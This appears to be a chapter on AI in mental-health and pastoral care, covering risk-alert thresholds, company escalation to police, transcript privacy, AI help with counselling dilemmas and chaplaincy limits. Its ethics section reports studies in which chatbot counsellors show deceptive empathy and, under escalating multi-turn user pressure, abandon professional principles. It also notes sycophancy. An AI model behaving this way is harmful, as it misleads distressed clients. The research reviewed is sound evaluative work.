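R is the estimated risk, S the severity of the client's symptoms and E the therapist's experience, each on a scale from 0 to 1. V measures how sharply the client's mood swings during the session. If R is above 0.7, the supervisor immediately gets an alert with the lines of transcript that prompted it. If R is between 0.4 and 0.7, the session only moves up the review list.

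A client whose risk the model rates at the maximum would score 0.575 if she had moderate symptoms (S = 0.5), spoke evenly (V = 0) and saw a very experienced therapist (E = 1). That is too low for an immediate alert. With a complete beginner, she would score 0.825 and trigger one. Novices do need more help, but calm clients of experienced therapists also kill themselves. The rule that clients with suicidal thoughts skip the queue covers some of these cases, but for everyone else the wait depends on the weights and the cut-off.

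Most vendors don't publish the formula their tools use to flag clients, and a clinician often can't find out why a client was or wasn't flagged. She can still read the conversation, but the words alone may mislead her, because people also write about violence in anger, as fiction or as a joke. Unlike a classifier, which has to sort what the client has already typed, a therapist in doubt can ask him what he meant.

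### How many alerts are real?

In a hypothetical example, a service has 10,000 conversations, 50 of which involve acute risk. Its detector catches 90% of those 50 and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,950, which is better than many real tools could achieve. It raises 45 true alerts, misses 5, and raises 199 false alarms. About 18% of the 244 alerts are real.

False alarms outnumber correct alerts because acute risk is rare. The same detector would be right in 83% of its alerts in a crisis service where one conversation in ten involved acute risk, but in only about 2% in a general chatbot where 5 conversations in 10,000 did. A developer that measured a detector's reliability in a clinic therefore can't promise the same reliability to a school or an employer.

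If the service automatically sent the police to every flagged client, 199 of the 244 visits would go to people in no acute danger. Some of them would be distressed and might welcome a phone call, but an officer at the door can frighten or humiliate someone and make a confused situation dangerous. Automatic calls to family carry a different risk, because a client might be living with the person who hurts her, and he would learn from the call that she has been talking.

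Staff could read each alert first. Reading 244 alerts at ten minutes each would take about 41 hours. If the reviewers recognised 90% of the real cases and dismissed 95% of the false ones, the service would contact about 50 people, four in five of them in real danger. But the reviewers would also dismiss four or five people who needed help, in addition to the five the detector never flagged.

The service could also change the threshold. The table adds two equally invented settings.

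| Setting | At-risk clients caught, of 50 | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.5%) | 35 | 50 | 41% | 14 hours |
| Middle (90%, 2%) | 45 | 199 | 18% | 41 hours |
| Loose (98%, 8%) | 49 | 796 | 6% | 141 hours |

Moving from the strict setting to the middle one catches ten more people in danger, with about 15 extra false alarms for each. Moving from the middle setting to the loose one catches four more, with about 150 extra false alarms for each. Engineering can't settle whether catching one more person in danger justifies 150 false alarms, because that depends on what a false alarm does to someone. That many false alarms are easily justified if each one only puts a crisis number on the screen, but probably not if each one sends the police.

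A service therefore needs a separate threshold for each response. The threshold for showing a helpline should be low, the one for waking the person on call should be higher, and the tool should never contact the police automatically. The developer should supply figures like those in the table, since only it can measure them across many users. The clinic should choose the settings, because it knows who is on call and is responsible for the result. Clients should also have a say, since both kinds of error harm them. A clinic that keeps the default settings is also making a choice, often without anyone there knowing it.

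### Whom the chatbot companies tell

General chatbots have no counsellor to alert, so their makers have built procedures of their own. OpenAI's differ according to who is in danger.

For adults at risk of suicide, the main channel is a contact they choose themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how a user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept. If the software later detects a serious self-harm concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start the conversation. A small trained team then reviews the case, which OpenAI aims to complete in under an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact gets a short message that gives the general reason and asks them to check in, but doesn't include a transcript.

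This design respects the user more than an automatic call to her family would, because she agrees in advance, picks the person and learns of the possible alert first. The alert is human-in-the-loop, while the chat is human-on-the-loop. But the design protects only people who have someone to name and who sign up while they are well enough to think of it. If Dana had turned to ChatGPT at 1:40 on Sunday morning without having named a contact, OpenAI would not have contacted anyone. The company wrote in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, and in its 2026 statements it mentions police referral only for danger to others.

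Parents can receive alerts from ChatGPT by linking their account to their teenager's. An OpenAI executive told Engadget that full-time employees review all flagged content first and that the company aims to notify parents within an hour. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts and received no alerts. OpenAI replied that alerts can take a few hours to start working after accounts are linked, and that a technical fault may have added to the delay. If so, the test is weak evidence about accounts linked months ago, but a parent who links accounts tonight because she is worried would presumably face the same delay. California's Adam's Law will make parental alerts and crisis referrals legal requirements when it takes effect in July 2027, according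 to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026).

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes software that flags accounts, trained staff who read them in context, and a closer investigation of the most serious cases. The company notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Its criteria are flexible because a user may never mention the target, means or timing of an attack. A therapist in California has no duty to act until there is a reasonably identifiable victim, so OpenAI may report people whom a therapist would not have to report. A therapist can also question the client before deciding, while OpenAI's published procedure relies on what the user has typed and done.

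OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown by outcome or place. Without outcomes, outsiders can't tell how many of the referrals involved real danger, which they would need to know for the false-alarm calculation. OpenAI has promised a first safety report in early 2027.

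OpenAI will also let ChatGPT end a chat, with no human involved, when a user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone. This may interrupt escalating thoughts of violence, but it could also cut off someone who was starting to talk himself out of acting on them. The company has published no figures on which happens more often.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also has staff review flagged chats and reports some to the police. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office* describes a woman who said she used Claude as a diary. In September 2026, a user named "Carli" told Claude that she would shoot up the local sheriff's office, and a message the next day allegedly mentioned a new gun. Anthropic's reviewers told the police, who arrested her on a felony charge. It was at least the third such conversation to reach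 the police since August. Anthropic's privacy policy allows disclosure to prevent serious harm to people or property, whereas most therapists could not break confidentiality to protect property alone.

Companies also face criticism for staying silent. British Columbia has sued OpenAI for not warning the police about a user who later carried out a shooting in Tumbler Ridge. According to the lawsuit, the company had identified the user's account eight months before the shooting. A company that fears such lawsuits more than complaints about needless police visits will tend to report too much.

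### Assessing the person and acting

An alert can flag a conversation that looks dangerous, but someone has to talk to the client to learn whether she is in danger. A counsellor who phones Dana can ask whether she has a plan and the means to carry it out, and who else is in the house, and can listen to how she answers. The two of them might then agree on something that no alert threshold could have produced, such as Dana staying with her sister and coming in on Monday.

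Software can help with this step by showing the counsellor the exact messages and any similar earlier ones, and by prompting her with questions she might forget at two in the morning. It could also ask Dana some questions directly. Morgado cites research in which AI-assisted interviews matched people's self-reported diagnoses better than standard rating scales did. But diagnosing someone is different from assessing the danger they are in tonight, and a person who fears a visit from the police may lie to a program as readily as to a counsellor.

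The people chatbot companies notify are often badly placed to make this assessment. A trusted contact is usually a friend who receives a link to some guidance. Police officers may know nothing about the person beyond the messages, and may arrive too late to prevent harm. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026) describes a South Korean man who was angry at Claude's answers and threatened on 24 November 2026 to bomb Anthropic's headquarters. The company contacted the FBI, which passed the case to the South Korean police, who traced his internet address. Officers reached his home on 2 December, eight days after the threat. They found no explosives and decided that he posed no danger, though they were still considering charges.

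A developer can block an account, but it can't admit a person to hospital against her will. State law gives that power to particular people, such as police officers and certain clinicians, who are expected to judge the person in front of them. Even a highly accurate detector would therefore leave the decision with a human, and its accuracy would mainly affect how often that human hears about the right person in time.

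### Who else hears the disclosure

Before AI scribes, a counsellor might have summed up an outburst as "client expressed anger towards her former husband". An AI scribe's transcript keeps every word, and the client may not know who else can read it.

The Illinois General Assembly's *225 ILCS 155/15* (2025) bars a professional who records or transcribes sessions from using AI for supplementary support, such as therapy notes, until the client has been told in writing that AI will be used and for what specific purpose, and has consented. Because the rule applies only when sessions are recorded or transcribed, it does not cover a counsellor who types her own recollections into an AI tool after the session, though health privacy law still applies.

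Colorado goes further. According to a summary by the policy site PolicyRisk, consent must be explicit and in writing, and a line in the general terms of service doesn't count. Consent covers later sessions until the purpose or manner of use changes materially, and then the therapist must ask again. Clients can refuse or withdraw consent without being denied psychotherapy. Therapists who break the state's AI rules risk professional discipline under the Colorado General Assembly's act.

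The guarantee of continued care matters because a client who has waited months for an appointment is likely to sign whatever consent form the clinic offers. The Illinois section has no such guarantee, although the Act defines consent as voluntary and revocable. Even in Colorado, the clinic may already have four transcripts if a client withdraws consent in the fifth session, so she should ask at the start how long it keeps them and whether it can delete them.

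Consent to transcription also does not cover every later use of the data. Morgado distinguishes between the clinic or app that controls the data, the cloud and AI companies that process it, and third parties such as insurers and advertisers. Their obligations differ, and some have a commercial interest in the data. *Pedagogical AI in Mental Health* proposes keeping recordings on the institution's own computers, removing identifying details before analysis and logging every access. The researchers chose a small model partly to make this possible. American health privacy law allows a clinic to send identifiable sessions to an outside AI company that signs the required contract, although the researchers believe it forbids sending them to outside AI services.

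Clients should also be able to refuse separately to have their sessions used to train AI models. The same researchers note that a clinic could retrain their model on its own sessions over a weekend. This might make the tool better at recognising distress in local clients. But removing names does not always make a story anonymous, and deleting a transcript does not remove what a model has already learned from it. Consumer chatbots generally use conversations for training unless the user opts out, and few people will think to do that while discussing their personal lives.

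A court may also seek to learn what a client disclosed. Confidentiality limits what a therapist can volunteer, while privilege lets the client keep the disclosure out of legal proceedings. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court recognised a privilege in federal courts for confidential communications between a patient and a licensed psychotherapist, including a clinical social worker. ChatGPT has no licence, so a conversation with it almost certainly isn't covered. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York similarly ruled that attorney-client privilege did not cover a defendant's exchanges with Claude.

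A clinic's own between-session tool is a harder case because a client could argue that she was communicating with her therapist through it, much as if she had left a message with the receptionist. The confidentiality clause in the Illinois General Assembly's *HB1806* protects records that a licensed professional keeps, which should help once the conversation is in the client's file. The protection for a copy that stays on the developer's servers is less clear.

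In its report for the second half of 2025, OpenAI counted 75 government requests for the content of conversations and disclosed data in response to 62. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 such requests for the first half of 2026, nearly twice as many. These numbers are small for a service with more than 900 million weekly users, but they don't include conversations that the company reports on its own initiative.

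Dana's drinking could matter in court, for instance after a car accident. If she had told only her counsellor, she could usually claim privilege over the conversation, though courts make exceptions when a client puts her own mental health at issue. If she had also told ChatGPT, the other side could ask for the chat.

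## Can an ethical dilemma in counselling be handed to an AI tool?

An ethical dilemma here means a case in which two professional duties conflict and no rule settles which comes first. When a rule does settle it, the counsellor only has to find and follow the rule. For example, a therapist who suspects child abuse has to report it, even if she loses the client's trust by doing so. But many other disclosures put nobody in danger, and the law may then leave her with duties she can't all meet.

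The American Counseling Association's *2014 ACA Code of Ethics* (2014) expects counsellors who face a dilemma to use a credible decision model that can withstand public scrutiny, but it doesn't prescribe one. The association publishes a model of its own, by Holly Forester-Miller and Thomas Davis, in the American Counseling Association's *Practitioner's Guide to Ethical Decision Making*. It has seven steps:

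1. Identify the problem, separating facts from suspicions.
2. Apply the code of ethics. If a standard is specific and clear, follow it.
3. Work out which principles conflict and which takes priority, with help from the literature and from experienced colleagues.
4. List as many courses of action as possible without judging them yet.
5. Weigh the consequences for everyone involved, and choose.
6. Test the choice.
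7. Act on it, and check later what happened.

The principles in the third step are autonomy (respecting people's own choices), justice, beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and fidelity (keeping commitments). An AI tool can produce text for all seven steps, so we need to ask how useful that text is at each one.

### A secret in couple therapy

Ruth and Neil, an invented couple, have been seeing a therapist for two months. At the first session, the therapist promised not to keep secrets from either of them. Between sessions, each can write to the clinic's AI tool, and the therapist gets a summary. According to Thursday's summary, Neil disclosed an affair with a colleague, feels guilty and doesn't want Ruth to know. The couple's next session is on Monday.

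If the therapist says nothing, she breaks her promise to Ruth, but if she tells Ruth, she reveals something Neil may have thought he was writing in private.

The tool has already affected the first step, because the therapist knows only what the summary contains. The program may have written "affair" where Neil described a kiss at a conference. She needs to read what he wrote and find out whether anyone told him that she sees these summaries. A chatbot could remind her to check both points, but it has no access to what the clinic's receptionist told Neil when he signed up.

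AI is most useful at the second step. A current model can probably find the relevant parts of the code in seconds. One standard, on counselling two people who have a relationship, requires the counsellor to clarify at the outset who the client is, and to clarify, adjust or withdraw from her roles if they may conflict. Another requires her to explain the role of technology in the service. The confidentiality section treats the couple as the client unless everyone agrees otherwise, and calls for a written agreement about what stays private. None of these standards specifies whether Ruth should hear about the affair.

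A model may also cite outdated rules. *Understanding the Upcoming Changes to the ACA Code of Ethics* (2026), from the counsellors' certification body NBCC, reports that the American Counseling Association planned to put a revised code to its governing board in autumn 2026, with separate guidelines on AI. A model trained before the revision could keep quoting the 2014 code. The therapist can easily catch this kind of mistake, because looking up a cited standard takes only a minute.

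The third step is harder, though a model can lay out the conflict reasonably well. Fidelity favours keeping the promise to Ruth. Autonomy supports Neil's wish to control what others learn about him, but also Ruth's interest in knowing the facts before she decides about her marriage. The association's guide lists five principles, while its code has a sixth, veracity, which means dealing truthfully with people. A therapist who asks a chatbot to apply the guide's five principles to Neil's secret might therefore get an orderly analysis with no separate mention of truthfulness.

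Somebody then has to rank the principles. In theory they have equal weight, so Forester-Miller and Davis leave the ranking to the counsellor's professional judgement. A chatbot will supply a ranking if she asks, but that ranking has no more authority than her own.

The ranking also depends on what the therapist promised. The University of Minnesota's *9.2 Ethical Considerations* describes a "no-secrets policy", under which a couple's counsellor may need to disclose significant information that one partner shared privately, if it bears on the goals of the counselling. The word "may" allows different interpretations. Ruth perhaps thought the therapist would tell her anything important. Neil perhaps thought the therapist had promised only not to help him hide things, and that this covered phone calls to the therapist but not conversations with a chatbot. If an AI scribe recorded the first session,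 software can retrieve the exact words, but only Neil and Ruth can explain how they understood them, and the therapist can hardly ask Ruth this week without alarming her.

For the fourth step, the therapist is supposed to collect options without judging them, which a language model does quickly. It might suggest that she:

- say nothing and continue;
- tell Ruth herself;
- withdraw from the couple's treatment and refer them elsewhere;
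- tell Neil what she has read and ask him to tell Ruth by a certain date, with her help if he wants it;
- cancel Monday's session and see Neil alone first.

The therapist can also use an AI model to find objections to each option. If she withdraws without an explanation, Ruth will still guess that something is wrong. If she stays silent for even two sessions, she takes part in deceiving Ruth while Ruth pays her for help. If the therapist has forgotten Ruth's sexual health, the model's answer will include it. The answer may also list the colleague and any children among the people affected, but that doesn't settle how much weight to give the interests of the colleague, who is nobody's client. *Steps in Ethical Decision Making* (Pope, Velasquez and colleagues, 2021) puts the questions of who is affected and who the client is near the start of its rival decision-making model. That order suits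 this case better because nearly everything else depends on the answers.

Forester-Miller and Davis have the counsellor test her choice by asking whether she would treat others the same way, whether she would want the press to report what she did, and whether she could recommend it to another counsellor in the same situation. She can use AI for the first test by describing the case again with Ruth as the one having the affair and seeing whether the advice changes. If it does, the model's advice is unreliable on this case, and she might ask herself whether her own view would have changed too.

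The therapist has to take the last step herself. She might rehearse the phone call to Neil with a chatbot, and the rehearsal might improve it. But if Ruth asks her on Monday week how long she has known, the therapist will have to answer, and Ruth will judge her by what she says.

The therapist could have made this dilemma much less likely by telling the couple at the first session that her promise covered the tool and that she would read the summaries. Neil might then have written nothing, or he might have written what he did because he wanted her to find out.

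### How well do models follow counselling ethics?

Most of the published tests measure something other than solving dilemmas. They check whether a model acting as a counsellor breaks professional rules.

The best-known study comes from Brown University in Rhode Island. Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, in *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, worked for 18 months with three licensed psychologists and seven trained peer counsellors. They analysed 137 sessions. In 110 of these, peer counsellors sought help for themselves from a model prompted to use cognitive behavioural therapy, and the other 27 were simulated. According to Psychiatric News' *Chatbot Psychotherapists Prone to Serious Ethical Violations*, the models included versions of GPT, Claude and Llama. The researchers described 15 kinds of violation under five headings:

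- failing to understand the user's circumstances, and so giving one-size-fits-all advice;
- collaborating poorly, for instance by leaving the user little room to steer the session;
- deceptive empathy, such as "I understand" from a program that doesn't;
- unfair discrimination, including cultural insensitivity;
- handling safety and crises badly.

The study is good evidence that these failures occur and gives useful terms for them. It was not designed to measure how often they occur, and it had no comparison group of human counsellors, who also sometimes give one-size-fits-all advice. It came out in October 2025, so the models in it are now old. The category of deceptive empathy will probably still apply to newer models, because it depends on what a program is rather than how well it performs.

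*PsychEthicsBench* (Shen, Fong and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 fairly small open models on 392 principles from Australian codes for psychologists and psychiatrists. On multiple-choice questions, the best model got about 81% exactly right. Llama 2 scored 49%, while MentaLLaMA, a version of it trained further on mental health material, scored 21%. The models often cited American bodies even when the question specified Australia. These scores come from older models and are not a fair basis for judging a 2026 model, but they give clinics reason not to assume that a product sold as a "mental health model" will answer ethics questions better than a general one.

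Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Support Crosses the Line*, tested newer systems with 1,058 scenarios built around 106 principles from Chinese laws and professional codes. A simulated user made a request and then kept pushing for up to 15 turns, using ten tactics such as claiming urgency, citing an expert, or saying they trusted only the model. Before each message, a search program tried different tactics and favoured those that had produced a violation in trial runs. In the paper's illustration, a model first helps a user reflect on a troubled relationship without deciding for them, but after more pressure it recommends ending the relationship.

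GPT-5.5 did best of the nine models, violating a principle in 7.47% of first replies and 31.00% of conversations overall. The older GPT-4.1 did so in 13.04% and 51.98%, respectively. ChatCounselor, a model specialised for mental health, failed in 94.14% of conversations.

Part of the rise from 7% to 31% is due to the number of replies. Among the scenarios that GPT-5.5 handled properly at first, about a quarter went wrong later, or roughly 2% per further reply. The search also looked for weak points that an ordinary user might never find, and another language model acted as both the user and the judge. The percentages are therefore not estimates of how often clients get unethical replies, but they do show that a good first answer is weak evidence that the tenth will be good. A therapist who badly wants permission to keep Neil's secret could unintentionally apply the same pressure by rephrasing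 her question until she gets the answer she hoped for.

In all these tests, the model is supposed to respect a particular principle. Grading an answer about Ruth and Neil is harder because, according to Forester-Miller and Davis, there is "rarely one right answer" to a complex dilemma. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) partly avoids this difficulty by scoring a model's reasoning, from 1 to 5, on each of the American Psychological Association's five general principles. A high score would show that the model's reasoning covered the considerations a thoughtful psychologist would raise, but not that it gave them the right weight. A better test might put the same dilemmas to fifty experienced counsellors and check whether the model's answers fall within the range of theirs and mention that the range is wide.

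### Do people notice when AI moral advice changes their minds?

The most direct evidence is a 2023 experiment by Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl, *ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment*. They asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and its answers varied. They then showed each of 767 Americans one of its answers, either for or against the sacrifice, and asked them to judge a dilemma of this kind. Participants' judgements shifted toward the advice they read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80% said they would have made the same judgement without it.

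The version of ChatGPT in that study dates from late 2022, and newer models may be more consistent. But participants were poor judges of how far the advice had moved them, and better software won't obviously correct that human error. Consistency could even make the problem worse in one respect, because thousands of counsellors consulting the same model would all lean the same way and have no reason to notice.

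The wording of the question can also affect the advice. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (2025), found that the models they tested had a stronger bias towards inaction than people did, and that most of them tended to answer "no" however the question was put. A therapist who asked such a model "Should I tell Ruth?" and then "Should I keep this from Ruth?" might have got "no" both times. These models are also out of date, but she can test a current one by asking it both questions.

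In the 2023 experiment, members of the public judged an artificial problem about strangers. A trained counsellor who knows the couple may be harder to sway, or she may be easier to sway because she is anxious and wants the matter settled before Monday. There seems to be no such experiment on counsellors. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) calls for controlled studies of whether people rate a model's advice more highly because the model appears neutral and appears to understand them.

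Until someone runs such a study, the sensible precaution is to decide before asking the chatbot, which also helps somewhat with diagnoses. Deciding first has an extra benefit for a moral question, because if the therapist writes down on Thursday night what she means to do and why, she can see on Friday whether the chatbot changed her mind. She could not reliably judge that from memory.

### Owning the reasons

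Even if a future model gave excellent advice and nobody could find a slant in it, some people would still object to a therapist who simply followed it. They think a person who makes a moral decision must understand and accept the reasons for it, and be able to defend them to the people affected. If Ruth asks why the therapist went on treating them after she knew, "the software advised it" explains how the decision came about but doesn't justify it to her.

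The philosopher Alison Hills makes this point more precisely in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Someone who accepts a moral claim only because an adviser made it may believe something true, but she lacks moral understanding, which includes being able to explain why the claim is true and to work out what follows in a slightly different case. The therapist will need that ability almost at once. Neil may tell her that he ended the affair last week, or that Ruth already suspects, and she will have to answer before she can consult anything.

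David Enoch argues in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that if an adviser is more likely than you to be right, ignoring the advice increases the risk that you will wrong someone else. If Ruth and Neil's therapist ignored such an adviser, she would have to justify exposing them to a greater risk of a bad decision for the satisfaction of reasoning for herself.

Enoch's argument depends on knowing that the adviser is more reliable than the therapist. That is possible where a rule settles the question, and a therapist is sensible to trust a well-tested tool over her own memory of the code. For real dilemmas, no adviser has a track record that shows greater reliability, and it is hard to see how anyone could build one when experienced counsellors disagree about the answers. The therapist also owes her clients more than a good outcome. Under the American Counseling Association's code, counsellors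 should work with clients on decisions, and she can't do that if she doesn't understand the reasons herself.

The more common reply to the objection is that counsellors have always taken their dilemmas to colleagues and supervisors, as they are supposed to under the association's model. On this view, if a colleague's advice doesn't take the decision away from the therapist, a chatbot's advice shouldn't either.

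The comparison is fair in several respects. Neither adviser has met Ruth and Neil, and both depend on the therapist's account of them. Either may be wrong, and a tired therapist can defer to a supervisor just as lazily as to a chatbot. If she hears an argument from a chatbot, thinks it through and accepts it, the reason becomes hers. A chatbot is also available on Thursday night, and she may tell it that she dislikes Neil, which she might hide from a colleague. So the argument about owning reasons rules out adopting a verdict without understanding it, but it doesn't rule out asking a chatbot for advice.

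Forester-Miller and Davis recommend consulting colleagues who also abide by the code, so that the adviser shares the therapist's duties, including confidentiality. A general chatbot has no such duties, and a therapist who types in the couple's details to ask about confidentiality may breach it by doing so. A licensing board also cannot discipline the chatbot for bad advice.

A supervisor also knows the therapist. She may remember that the therapist's own marriage ended over an affair, or that the therapist went easy on the last client who reminded her of her brother. Forester-Miller and Davis value consultation partly because colleagues can spot what the counsellor isn't seeing objectively. A model that receives only the therapist's account has little to correct it with, and a sycophantic model will make that account more persuasive. A tool with access to months of her session transcripts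 might also detect a pattern such as going easy on certain clients.

Deferring to a supervisor is sometimes right, particularly for a trainee. The supervisor then shares responsibility, can ask the following week whether the trainee spoke to Neil, and can join the session if it goes badly. The association's guide tells counsellors to record in the client's file how they reached a decision. If Ruth complains, a supervisor named in the file will have to explain the advice, but if the file names only a chatbot, the therapist will have to explain the decision alone.

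## What must stay human in chaplaincy and pastoral care?

Pastoral care is the help that religious communities give people who are sick, dying, bereaved or in some other trouble. As in therapy, somebody listens to a person in distress. But a counsellor's authority usually comes from her training and licence, while a priest, rabbi or imam gets his from the community that ordained or appointed him, and he seldom needs a licence to counsel anyone. He may also do things a therapist doesn't, such as anoint the dying, pronounce God's forgiveness, or tell someone that the way they are living is wrong.

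Suppose Dana was drunk on the night her mother died and slept through the hospital's call. Her counsellor would probably explore her guilt and help her live with it. A priest might agree that she had done something wrong, hear her confession and absolve her.

Aaron Fuller, a Lutheran minister and military chaplain, bases an argument on this difference in *There's an App for That*, an essay in the Evangelical Lutheran Church in America's *Journal of Lutheran Ethics*. In 2025 he joined a research project on emergency trauma nurses with moral injury, the suffering people experience after they or others violate their deepest moral beliefs. The project's leaders wanted AI chaplain avatars to provide the spiritual care instead of human chaplains. Fuller and other chaplains asked which faith an avatar would represent and how its makers would keep it free of religious bias, as the organisation's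 policies and the US Constitution required. The designers had adequate technical answers about confidentiality and adjusting replies to a nurse's faith, but not about the nurses' own morality and mixed beliefs. The objections led to the project being suspended indefinitely. Fuller reports no results, so this episode doesn't show whether the avatars would have helped.

Fuller's deeper objection is about the purpose of care. He quotes the philosopher David Rodin, who thinks that what looks like a disorder may be a morally healthy reaction to a grave wrong. A nurse who believes she made the wrong choice about life-saving care may need to work out whether it was wrong before anyone tries to relieve her distress. Fuller concedes that AI might be enough if pastoral care were only about reducing pain. But he thinks an app that recommends forgiveness can't judge whether forgiving is right in a particular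 person's case.

His evidence for that last claim is thin. It comes mainly from the theologian Danielle Tumminio Hansen, who tried several spiritual apps while in hospital. When she asked whether her injury was the result of sin, she got platitudes or summaries of doctrine. The prayers she requested were better, but they lacked detail about her situation. A better model might first prompt her to explain why she thought she was being punished. This part of the objection could therefore weaken as the software improves, though an app would still not be a representative of her church.

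### What chaplaincy experts would reserve

In *Artificial Intelligence in Spiritual Care*, Winiger and colleagues (2026) used a Delphi study to find out where people in the field would set limits on AI. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously, see how the group answered, and may then revise their answers. The researchers invited 149 people, including certified chaplains, heads of chaplaincy departments, academics and specialists in the ethics of religious technology. In the first round, between May and September 2025, 102 of them answered ten rated questions and 14 open ones. The researchers sorted the 2,668 written comments into themes, which they used to build a second questionnaire of 213 items. By January 2026, 83 of the 102 had completed it.

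The table shows some of the second-round votes, excluding people who answered "do not know". "Strong" means that at least 80% agreed and the answers were close together. "Moderate" means that 60 to 79% agreed, with the same closeness requirement.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Any use must rest on evidence of safety and effectiveness | 100% | Strong |
| AI's role in ethical and moral decisions needs a limit | 96.3% | Strong |
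| AI is only a support tool, and a human has final responsibility | 94.9% | Strong |
| AI must not perform sacraments or lead rituals | 86.8% | Strong |
| AI may provide simple or routine care independently | 71.4% | Moderate |
| Sacraments and rituals performed by AI are invalid or inappropriate | 70.8% | None |
| Benefit to the patient matters, not whether the carer is human | 60.3% | Moderate |
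| Moral decisions should rest with religious authorities | 40.8% | None |

The vote counts imply that at least 47 of the 83 experts agreed both that AI is only a support tool and that it may provide care independently. These positions are hard to reconcile. The experts may have had in mind a human-on-the-loop arrangement, in which a chatbot handles simple requests and a chaplain is responsible for the service, or something as harmless as a reminder about Sunday worship. The study did not examine how supervision would work in practice, so the vote is of little help to a hospital deciding whether a chatbot may talk to a frightened patient at night.

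The share of experts who expected that AI could take over some tasks in future also rose, from 53.9% in the first round to 80% in the second. More than half of those who answered both times changed their rating. They may have been persuaded by seeing the group's answers and comments, by the months of AI progress between the rounds, or by both. But the question was about what AI might be able to do, and "some tasks" could mean paperwork. Nearly all the experts (94.9%) expected that AI could eventually replace the human in administrative work, compared with 32.9% for ritual tasks. The ritual item also covered both leading ceremonies and guiding meditations, and apps already guide meditations.

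Winiger and colleagues emphasise that the panel agreed more on limits than on the reasons for them. It reached strong agreement on three-quarters of the proposed limits, compared with 42% of the theological and ethical items. The researchers call this "incompletely theorized agreement", the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's term for agreeing on what to do without agreeing on why. A Catholic may oppose an AI-led funeral because of her beliefs about ordination, and a humanist chaplain because mourners deserve a person. They can still write the same hospital policy, but they may disagree over a new case, such as a widow who asks for a chatbot to read her husband's favourite psalm.

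The gap between limits and reasons is probably smaller than the numbers make it look, though. Seven in ten experts agreed that AI rituals are invalid or inappropriate, but the item didn't reach consensus because the answers were too spread out. Someone can also want humans to make moral decisions without wanting religious authorities to make them. Most hospital chaplains would say the decision belongs to the patient, so they could reject the last statement in the table and still fully agree on why a machine shouldn't decide.

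Nearly half the experts (45.8%) thought the benefits of AI in spiritual care outweigh the risks, and only 14.5% thought the reverse. They ranked better screening and triage as the greatest benefit and loss of human connection as the greatest risk. A program that searches patients' records for signs of spiritual distress could easily bring both. It might send a chaplain to someone she would have missed, but it might also give a hospital a reason to stop her from simply walking round the ward.

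The panel doesn't represent religions worldwide. Of the 83 experts in the final round, 80 worked in North America or Europe. At least 53 were Christian, four were Jewish, three were Muslim, three were Buddhist, and 16 gave no religion. The researchers found no clear differences between religious groups, but they were unlikely to detect any with groups as small as three people. Three members of the research team sat on the panel, and no patients took part.

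### Conscience, mortality and presence

Catholic teaching gives the most developed reasons for keeping people in charge. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), the Vatican's doctrinal note on artificial and human intelligence, bases its case on moral agency, saying that only a human being acts freely, hears the voice of conscience and accepts the consequences of a decision. It says a machine can make what Pope Francis called a "technical choice" among options, but a person decides in the heart. The note concludes that ultimate responsibility must rest with human decision-makers and that somebody must be accountable at each stage. A priest who adopts a chatbot's advice on a failing marriage therefore can't pass the responsibility to the chatbot.

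Unlike the secular argument from accountability, this one does not depend on legislation, because no law could give a chatbot a conscience. But it persuades only people who share its view of the human person or hold a similar one.

A second argument concerns empathy. In its note, the Vatican holds that no AI application can experience empathy, because emotion involves the whole person, including the body, and because true empathy includes understanding what someone's silences mean. This is a reason to have a human carer present, whoever makes the decisions. The Vatican welcomes tools that help people form genuine connections, but objects when technology replaces relationships with God or with other people. A parish could therefore use software to detect that a widower has stopped coming to Mass, provided that somebody then visits him.

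Pope Leo XIV returned to the subject in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal papal letter on teaching) signed on 15 May 2026, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026) reports that he worries people who talk to chatbots may lose the desire to seek out other people at all. Researchers could test this prediction among churchgoers. If people who pray with an app turn out to attend church more often, there would be much less reason for this worry, but the argument about conscience would be unaffected.

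Catholic institutions have begun to turn this teaching into working principles. Catholic Health Australia (2026) wants the therapeutic relationship to remain "a moral encounter between persons". An article on norms for Catholic health care in Health Progress describes care as a work of mercy in which caregivers enter into another's suffering. Both principles would clearly exclude replacing a hospital's chaplains with avatars. They offer less guidance on a tool that records a chaplain's conversations and drafts her notes, which might free her to focus on the patient or tempt her to speak with the recording in mind.

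*Antiqua et Nova* also warns against idolatry, citing the Book of Wisdom on the worship of things made by human hands. Inside the Vatican's *Letter #20, 2025, Monday, February 3* (2025) reprints the passage. The warning is relevant to hospital care, as the Delphi researchers cite reports of people in delusional episodes who believed that a chatbot gave them access to a hidden spiritual reality. A chaplain and a psychiatrist would both want to know about such a conversation, for partly different reasons.

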